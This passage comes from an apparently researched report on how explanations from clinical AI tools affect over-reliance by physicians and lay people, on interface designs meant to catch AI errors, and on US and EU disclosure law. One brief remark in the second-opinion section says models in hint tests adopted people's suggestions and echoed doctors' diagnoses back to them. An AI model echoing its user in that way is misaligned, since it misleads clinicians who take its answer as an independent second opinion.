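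Relying on citations was sensible on the whole. The system answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% otherwise. But when physicians had the right answer and a citation seemed to support a wrong one, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases. That is a small sample, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Some physicians may have rated a citation as supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

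These physicians had written down their own answers first, so having a prior opinion wasn't enough to protect them. Unlike a chain of thought, a citation lets a doctor check whether a source exists and says what the AI claims. But the doctor has to read the source closely to notice if it is about a slightly different kind of patient.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its verdict first. Among physicians given written explanations, the share the researchers classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes this as a form of automation bias. Across all cases, though, the order made no significant difference to either group's final accuracy.

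*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no overall harm from showing doctors the AI's opinion first. Seventy US doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own analysis first scored 82%. That difference could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors using only their usual resources scored 75%.

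The accuracy of the advice may explain the contrast. GPT-4 alone scored about 87% on these cases, so a doctor who relied on it would usually do better. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's output, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

Going second can also bias the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor had gone first, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who reads such a list as a second opinion may be getting their own opinion back. The models in the hint tests adopted other people's suggestions in a similar way. Software designers can avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer. Whether to make users commit to an answer first is a separate design question, with its own evidence.

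### Does it help to ask questions?

A chatbot seems to let doctors question an AI as they would a colleague, which they can't do with a heat map. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared people who could ask about an AI's predictions in a chat with people who used a dashboard of explanations. The chat group felt they understood the system better and trusted it more, but this did not protect them from its mistakes. Both groups over-relied on the AI, and the over-reliance was worse in a version where language models ran the conversation.

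*Show Me How* (2025) raises a similar concern about chatbots that help people act on counterfactual explanations. Novices seemed inclined to accept what the chatbot told them, while people who knew about the weaknesses of language models were more careful. The study didn't measure over-reliance directly.

Doctors who can ask an AI questions don't always do so. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a third of the doctors who had answered first never typed anything beyond the required information, but all of them still changed an answer after reading the AI's analysis. The customised system gave every doctor a table that compared their diagnoses with the AI's and listed the evidence for and against each, which may have covered what they would have asked. An earlier trial with the same cases and ordinary GPT-4 found no significant improvement over usual resources, so the table may have mattered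 more than the chat, though the two trials had different participants.

The layout of a chatbot's explanation can affect how much doctors trust it and how much mental effort it takes to use. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with a conversational AI that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Doctors trusted highlighted text most. Decision trees took the least mental effort, and flowcharts took the longest. Accuracy was about the same with all four, but the test could hardly have detected a difference because the doctors were choosing from three options and got more than 95% right even when the AI was less reliable.

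### The case against showing doctors the reasoning

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't offer a chain of thought as an explanation. The paper is a conceptual argument that uses medicine as its example, not an experiment with clinicians. They point out that phrases such as "on reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem to be thinking like a person. This becomes dangerous when the system also seems cleverer than the reader. Seeming to think isn't enough to make people defer to it, since we ignore other people's reasoning all the time. They cite a study in which some clinicians saw an explanation that contradicted medical facts and concluded that the model must know something they didn't.

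They also argue that faithfulness wouldn't solve the problem, because an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer and still persuade the reader. This is a fair warning against expecting better measurements of faithfulness to fix over-reliance. But their recommendation to discourage written reasons altogether goes further than the trials justify. The radiologists who got step-by-step reasoning made better diagnoses than those without AI, and followed bad advice no more often than those who got only a diagnosis. The evidence for keeping such explanations away from the public is stronger.

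### What is known about newer models

The skin, radiology and second-opinion trials all used versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models give better advice. Chanda and colleagues tested GPT-5 on its own, and it answered about 93% of their multiple-choice dermatology questions correctly. But their physicians worked with Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model newer than GPT-4, and wrong answers that seemed to have support still misled them.

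If lay people reacted to a more accurate AI exactly as they did in the skin experiment, written explanations would become more attractive. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, written explanations would add about 11.7 points to people's accuracy, compared with 7.4 for a plain prediction. But the AI's errors would be just as persuasive as before, and people would have less practice in spotting them.

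Some models, such as the newer DeepSeek model in Young's test, seem to acknowledge hints more often than earlier ones did, but this varies too much between developers to be assumed of any given model. None of these studies has repeated the comparison of explanation formats with a current model and practising doctors.

Evidence from real clinics is beginning to appear. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that a generative AI tool improved the quality of frontline clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change how patients fared in the short term. The trial tested the tool as a whole, so it can't show whether its explanations helped the clinicians or only its advice did.

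## Which interface designs help people catch the AI's errors?

An explanation helps people catch a mistake only if they check it, and checking takes effort. Designers can make checking easier or harder to skip. Both approaches can reduce over-reliance, but designs that slow people down also lead them to reject more good advice, and people tend to dislike those designs.

### When people bother to check

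Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh, mostly without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task, they have little reason to read it.

The researchers tested this idea with mazes. People recruited online had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

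On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Tracing a line through a maze that size is much quicker than solving it. The benefit disappeared when the researchers wrote out the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"). When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

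Medical explanations rarely expose an error as plainly as a route that a reader can check against a maze. A chart of Shapley values can describe the model perfectly without showing that the model is wrong about the patient. The closest hospital equivalent to the maze route is probably a claim about the patient's record. If an alert depends on a lactate reading, a nurse can check in seconds whether the reading is recent and belongs to the right patient.

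### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so the person has to think about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. The 199 people in the analysis looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the first design, people made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they clicked a button to see it. Comparison groups either had no AI or saw its suggestion and explanation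 immediately.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did far worse than people with no AI. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another.

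Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. If these rough figures held elsewhere, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. A hospital with a more accurate AI might still choose forcing if accepting wrong advice harmed its patients more than rejecting correct advice.

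Experts who decide first may also be too reluctant to change their minds. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, then gave a final answer. In 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes and abandoned 46 right answers. But when they rejected the AI's recommendation, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. Nobody in that comparison saw the AI's answer first, so we can't attribute the corrections to the order.

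When doctors decide first, patients may also be more accepting of diagnostic AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people read descriptions of medical consultations. Their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor had assessed the case independently before looking at the AI's output.

Designs that force operators to stop and think take time and annoy them. A 30-second wait on each of the roughly 80 daily decisions in Allegheny County's screening office would take 40 minutes of staff time a day. In the meal experiment, people caught the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in healthcare and law may tolerate more friction than consumers do. That is plausible for a cancer diagnosis, but less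 so for alerts that a nurse gets many times a shift.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among high scorers, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been chance. The researchers worry that forcing widens the gap between the two groups, but their evidence is mixed because both groups got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 percentage points.

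*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found no difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need for cognition. But its 288 participants judged loan applications using displays without cognitive forcing, so the result doesn't show whether forcing is fair to both groups.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would save time, but the software would need a way to recognise those cases.

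### Evidence for and against each option

A recommendation can fix a doctor's attention on one possibility. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which provides evidence and need not recommend anything. A doctor who suspects sepsis would ask for the evidence for and against it, then perhaps for and against heart failure. The software might rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the doctor would choose which to examine.

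Le and colleagues built a version of this using the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(finding | option) / P(finding | other options) ]

Suppose 60% of patients with sepsis have high lactate, compared with 20% of other patients. The weight for sepsis is log(0.6 / 0.2) = log 3, so the finding triples the odds of sepsis. A positive weight supports an option and a negative one counts against it.

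In the experiment, 302 lay people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw its prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction, so they didn't know which price range the evidence supported. The third could look at the evidence for and against each of the three price ranges, also without a prediction.

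| Display | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence on every option | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence on every option reduced over-reliance by about 21 points but raised under-reliance by about 7. The time people took did not differ significantly, and their stated probabilities were slightly more accurate. Some said they could see that two price ranges had similar support, which a single prediction would have hidden.

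The result may not carry over to a more accurate model. The design would lower overall accuracy with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who stopped agreeing with a wrong prediction had chosen the right price instead. The evidence can also be misleading. For one expensive house, it pointed strongly to a medium price, and every participant chose medium.

The experiment's model would be harder to use in medicine because it adds up the weights as if the findings were independent. High lactate and low blood pressure often occur together, so adding their weights could count much of the same evidence twice and make the case for sepsis look stronger to a doctor than the patient's condition justifies.

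### Showing when the AI is likely to be wrong

A system's overall accuracy is the same figure for every patient, so it can't help hospital staff decide which advice to doubt. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a study of 272 people. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on past cases similar to the current one did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

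This local reliability signal needs a good record of past cases with known answers and a sensible definition of "similar". If a hospital has treated only six patients like the present one, the AI's success rate on them is weak evidence of how reliable it will be for this one. A newly installed system has no local record.

Confidence scores are easier to provide, since most models already produce a number. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, and found the decision less tiring. Relying more on confident answers helps if those answers are usually right. Cau and Spano also cite an earlier experiment in which people followed confident predictions more often but did not become more accurate.

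Correcting an AI's confidence scores to match its success rate may not teach people to judge their own certainty. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measured the gap between participants' confidence and their accuracy. Among people who saw the AI's original scores, this gap fell from 0.063 to 0.041 between the first and third phases of the study. Among those who saw recalibrated scores, it did not clearly change. The finding is about people's confidence, so it doesn't justify giving doctors misleading risk estimates.

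Software can also abstain, giving no answer when the AI is unsure. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and half of its 20 least confident answers are wrong. If the software withholds those 20 answers, it will be right in 70 of the remaining 80 cases, or 87.5%. Staff would handle the other 20. This divides the cases between people and the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

Abstention does not prevent confident mistakes, and it leaves the hardest cases to staff. When an alert system abstains, a nurse who sees no alert may assume that the patient is safe, so the screen has to show that there is no score, and preferably why.

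### Links to the evidence and detail on demand

Stated reasons are easier to check when each one links to the underlying record. A nurse who sees "lactate 4.9" could open the laboratory result in one tap instead of searching the chart. Links to published sources take longer to check and can mislead even experts, as the dermatology experiment with citations showed.

Designers can keep the first screen short by showing further detail only on request. This saves time in routine cases, but people may not ask for the detail when the AI agrees with them, as the HIV clinic's staff suggested. The first screen should therefore include any fact that could overturn the decision, such as a missing test.

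### Feedback and training

People can learn when to trust an AI if they are told which of its answers were right, but in most experiments they aren't. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies and found that only ten gave participants the correct answers as they went along. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

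Berger and colleagues compared each human-AI pair with the better of the person and the AI working alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, the pair did better by 0.30, but the range (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Feedback may be part of why explanations worked on the large mazes, since those participants had practised with the AI and received the correct answers before the main task. But none of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies may account for the pattern.

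Feedback can fail when the operator's own decisions affect the outcome. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, with or without the label. The physicians learned whether each patient had recovered immediately after making their decision.

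The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, so the physicians' own choices made the false labels look right. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest, when the correct answer for both was 50. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the drug did nothing.

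The same thing could happen with sepsis alerts. If staff give antibiotics after every alert and most patients recover, they can't tell which patients needed treatment. Useful feedback would have to come from someone who reviews the case independently, ideally without knowing the AI's score.

Training that concentrates on the AI's errors could also make people too suspicious. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested an exercise in which people looked for an AI's weaknesses. On average, participants got 64% of tasks right with an AI that was right 80% of the time. They thought the AI had got less than 60% right and that they had done better than it. These averages cover all the study's conditions, so they don't show whether the exercise caused people to underrate the AI. Still, training examples should include the AI's successes in realistic proportions, or staff will learn an exaggerated error rate.

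### Using the AI as a second check

Hospitals can also bring in the AI after a professional has finished the work. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight sleep specialists to find brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The specialists worked without AI, with AI from the start, or with AI as a quality check afterwards. In some conditions, the AI's output came with explanations, such as markings on the signals that had influenced it.

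AI with explanations, used as a later check, improved the detection of individual events by a median of about 30% compared with AI without explanations. Both the explanations and the later check slowed the work. Most of the eight specialists preferred having the AI from the start, which was faster, and seven were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

The study had eight participants, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers also compared the specialists' results with the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, a comparison that favours people who follow the AI. Even so, a later check seems reasonable for recordings that a specialist can revisit, though it would be much less suitable for a patient who may need treatment within the hour.

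*Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) raises the same concern about time in eye clinics. It examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency as well as their accuracy. Hospitals need to know both, because spending longer on one patient leaves less time for others.

### Redesigning one alert screen

The following design is an untested illustration. It uses the hospital patient from earlier, who is 81 and has a lactate of 4.9 and a 34% predicted risk of dying. The software raises an alert at 20%. Suppose the original screen has a red banner reading "HIGH RISK: 34%" above a bar chart that gives 9 points to age and 15 to lactate.

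| Part of the design | Contents |
|---|---|
| Shown at once | The 34% risk and the 20% alert line; the lactate result with its time and a link to the laboratory report; the score with a normal lactate (16%); how similar past alerts turned out |
| Shown on request | The full bar chart, with the reference patient described; earlier scores; findings for and against possible causes |
| Logged | Everything the screen displayed; the software version; the nurse's response and its time; the doctor's first diagnosis; a reviewer's later verdict |
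| Left out | Overall accuracy; a separate confidence score; a written story about the patient; treatment advice |

The first change is to put the lactate result where the nurse will see it. With a normal lactate, the score would be 16%, below the alert line, so the alert would have no basis if the reading were wrong or outdated. The nurse can check the reading in one tap. If it is right, it is a good reason to examine the patient, whatever the software predicts. The screen should make clear that 16% is what the score would be with a normal lactate, not necessarily the patient's real risk.

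If nobody has measured lactate, the screen shows a request for the test instead of a score. Filling in a typical value could hide an abnormal level that makes the patient high-risk.

The local record comes next, and might read "Reviewers judged that 15 of 50 similar alerts needed urgent treatment." That is 30%, with an uncertainty range of about 19% to 44%. Counting deaths instead would be misleading, because prompt treatment after an alert may have saved some patients. The reviewers should also check some patients who had no alert, or the hospital won't learn which patients the software misses.

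The alert appears immediately, because a delay could harm a patient who is getting worse. The doctor must then pick a likely cause before opening the software's reasons. This only partly protects against being led by the AI, because the doctor already knows there was an alert.

The nurse then taps one of three equally easy buttons: "calling a doctor", "examined, no change" or "data wrong". If staff had to write a justification for dismissing an alert but not for accepting it, they would have a reason to accept it when busy, as some of the Allegheny screeners did.

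The bar chart moves to the second screen because it describes the model and is easy to misread as a list of causes. The findings for and against each possible cause would have to come from a different model, since this one predicts only death. If the hospital doesn't have such a model, it should leave those findings out rather than use a language model to make them up.

Overall accuracy belongs in staff training, where people can discuss what it means. A separate confidence score would put a second percentage next to the 34%, and many readers would confuse the two. A written story would take longer to check than the lactate result.

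Staff could get feedback from the log by going through a few reviewed cases each month, including correct alerts, false alarms and missed patients. If managers used the log to criticise individual nurses for dismissing alerts, the nurses would probably dismiss fewer alerts, including fewer false ones.

### What a test before release must measure

A hospital should test the design with the nurses and doctors who will use it, on cases with known answers. The test has to record separately how often they accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. It should compare the new screen with the old screen running the same AI, and with no AI.

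Asking staff whether they trust or understand the system is no substitute for testing whether they catch its errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Ratings can also understate how well a design works. Participants in Gurney and colleagues' report made better decisions without feeling that they understood the system better, and Cau and Spano's participants were more accurate with counterfactual explanations, although they found them harder to understand.

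A test of an interface should use real AI mistakes, about as common as they will be on the ward. If half the advice is wrong, as in the house-price experiment, any design that encourages doubt will look better than it is. Realistic error rates require a larger test. To detect a fall in over-reliance from 64% to 48%, as forcing achieved in the meal experiment, a hospital would need about 150 decisions on wrong advice for each version of the screen. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, that means about 750 cases per version, and more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

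The hospital should also time each decision, including any delay before treatment, and report results separately for junior and senior staff. It should count missed patients separately, since a nurse can over-rely on the absence of an alert. After the system's release, the hospital must continue these measurements and record what happens to patients.

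## What must operators and affected people be told by law?

Laws on explaining AI impose three separate duties. Organisations must inform the operator, so that a nurse knows what a risk score is based on. They must keep a human able to intervene, for instance by letting a caseworker override the score. They must also give reasons to the person affected, such as a parent who has lost a benefit. An organisation can meet one duty and fail the others. A nurse may have full documentation but no authority to dismiss an alert, and a family may not be told why they lost a benefit even though the caseworker was free to override the score.

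### How US medical software can avoid FDA review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much medical software. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations. The exemption has four conditions:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
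- It works from medical information, such as laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The first condition excludes all software that analyzes X-rays or scans, even if it provides good explanations. For tools that work from patient records, the last condition gives developers a strong commercial reason to provide explanations, because a tool that meets all four conditions can go on sale without FDA review.

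The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, recommends that developers use the software or its labelling to tell the professional the intended use, users and patients, as well as the inputs and how to obtain them. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind the algorithm and the results of clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag anything unknown, such as a missing test. These recommendations apply even if the software is proprietary, though developers may choose another approach that achieves the same purpose.

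For the hospital patient from earlier, the screen would have to show whether anyone had measured lactate. But most of the recommended information describes the software in general. The FDA says that seeing how the logic applied to a particular patient helps professionals. However, its recommendations for this condition don't include checking that an explanation is faithful, so a developer could follow them and still display a misleading bar chart.

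In January, the FDA relaxed its position on software that makes a single recommendation. Under its 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls the change a significant departure and concludes that such software can now count as exempt. Another law firm, Covington, reads the change more narrowly, and the guidance supports that reading. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third condition for exemption, but won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

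The FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions as a device, but now under the fourth condition instead of the third, because it considers a professional in a hurry unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can therefore be exempt from device regulation, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The alert for the hospital patient would almost certainly be a device for the same reason.

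The FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias, because people have less time to consider other information. It distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because no alert appeared. Cooley objects that the FDA's only cited support is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That support is thin, but newer medical experiments have also found over-reliance. The FDA's reasoning is weaker where it implies that professionals with enough time will properly review the basis for a recommendation. In the dermatology experiment, citations misled physicians even though they weren't treating emergencies.

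### Model cards and the decision to drop them

A separate federal rule covers software for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a voluntary certification programme for this software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to department figures reported in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

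Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to supply a "model card", a list of 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded it, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. Developers must also manage the risks of these tools.

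In December 2025, ONC proposed removing both duties as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the change and answered ONC's four reasons in turn:

| ONC's reason | California's answer |
|---|---|
| Most clinicians lack the time or training to use model cards, and no public evidence shows that anyone has opened one | Hospitals say they need this information from suppliers; if the cards are hard to use, ONC should improve them |
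| The expected savings and benefits have not appeared | Healthcare providers strongly support transparency, so this is no reason to abandon it |
| Other technology companies in healthcare don't face the same rule | Nearly all hospitals use certified software, so the standard influences the whole industry |
| Removing the cards will encourage innovation | Trusted, unbiased tools spread faster, and shared test results speed up development |

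California had been asking hospitals about their algorithms since 2022. Many told its investigators that they relied on the supplier's word that a tool was unbiased and generally couldn't see how the supplier had built it. California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency important.

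This evidence shows that hospitals want information, but it doesn't show that they used the cards. ONC's evidence is weak too, because the duty had been in force for less than a year when ONC made the proposal, and records of who opened a card would rarely be public. ONC is probably right about bedside nurses and doctors, but Nonalgorithmic argues that the cards' main readers were the committees that buy software and check its safety.

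Such a committee could have learned from a card for the first Epic sepsis model that antibiotics were an input, but it could also have learned this from the formula, which Epic says administrators could already see. Disclosing this information helps only if a hospital assigns someone to read it.

The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the rule eliminates the model cards. The $1.55 billion in that title is the estimated saving from the whole package. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, but removed only 14. It still dropped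 the model cards, although most people who commented on that plan opposed it.

In the final rule, ONC added that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Nonalgorithmic argues in response that many tools in health records fall outside FDA review, which leaves only the discrimination rule. That slightly overstates the gap, because a tool can stay outside FDA review only if its purpose includes letting professionals review the basis for its advice. Developers therefore still have a reason to disclose much of the same information, although no federal agency checks the disclosure before the tool goes on sale.

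The discrimination rule also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age. They will still have that duty after losing a standard way to get this information. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and to monitor the tools themselves. A large hospital could manage this, but a small one has less bargaining power and may face what Agyei calls an accountability vacuum.

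### What the EU's AI Act requires for operators

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out duties both to inform operators and to keep them in control. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, as well as systems used to decide on public benefits, assess credit or triage emergency patients.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly oblige a developer to explain each score.

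Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement matters because some Allegheny screeners could overrule the score but felt pressure not to.

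Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that organisations also have a more general duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but that the Act, as amended this year, doesn't require any particular level of understanding.

### Reasons for the person affected

In the United States, the best-known case on giving reasons for a decision is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge referred to his high scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and gave him six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated how the program weighed its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process because he couldn't challenge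 the score's accuracy.

The court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings with the score, including that the company has kept the weights secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether the program rates minority offenders too high. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

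Checking the inputs does protect defendants, since a conviction recorded under the wrong name could raise someone's score. But neither Loomis nor the judge could find out whether the program gave too much weight to his age or past offences. The warnings tell a judge to be cautious but not how far a score might be wrong, or in which direction, so it is hard to see what the judge should do differently.

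The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter approach to secrecy in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's credit too poor. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer asked for it.

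The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years instead of one."

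The word "actually" implies that the explanation has to be faithful, not just plausible. A true counterfactual meets this standard for the change it describes, even if it leaves out other influences on the decision.

The court held that a company can't refuse to disclose information just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. In Loomis, by contrast, nobody outside the company had to examine the weights. Independent inspection could be more useful to most people than seeing the formula themselves, if the authority employs people who can understand the formula.

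This GDPR right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A decision would normally fall outside the rule if a doctor or caseworker genuinely weighed the score along with other evidence.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the organisation to explain clearly the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation may be more useful to a parent than a chart of Shapley values, because it covers the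 caseworker's reasons as well as the software's role.

However, Article 86 covers only the uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as public benefits, credit and emergency triage. It doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. So a patient whose doctor follows a diagnostic tool has no right to an explanation under this article unless the tool also has a listed use.

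### When the European duties apply

Regulation 2026/1744, published in July 2026, postponed many of the AI Act's requirements. The new dates depend on the kind of system and on which part of the Act contains each article.

| Duty | Listed uses, such as public benefits or credit | AI in products such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Inform operators (Article 13) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
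| Allow human oversight (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Explain decisions to those affected (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, judging by its place in the Act | Not covered |

According to Cuatrecasas, the postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so on that reading it keeps the Act's original general date of 2 August 2026, and people can already ask for explanations.

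It is unclear whether people can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. An agency could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to the annex, which already lists the uses. Until a court settles the question, a benefits office would be safer preparing to answer requests.

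Even a willing office may find this difficult, because it would owe a parent an explanation now, while its software supplier doesn't have to provide the Article 13 information for another year. The wait could be much longer for older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

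### Can a person who sees the basis judge it?

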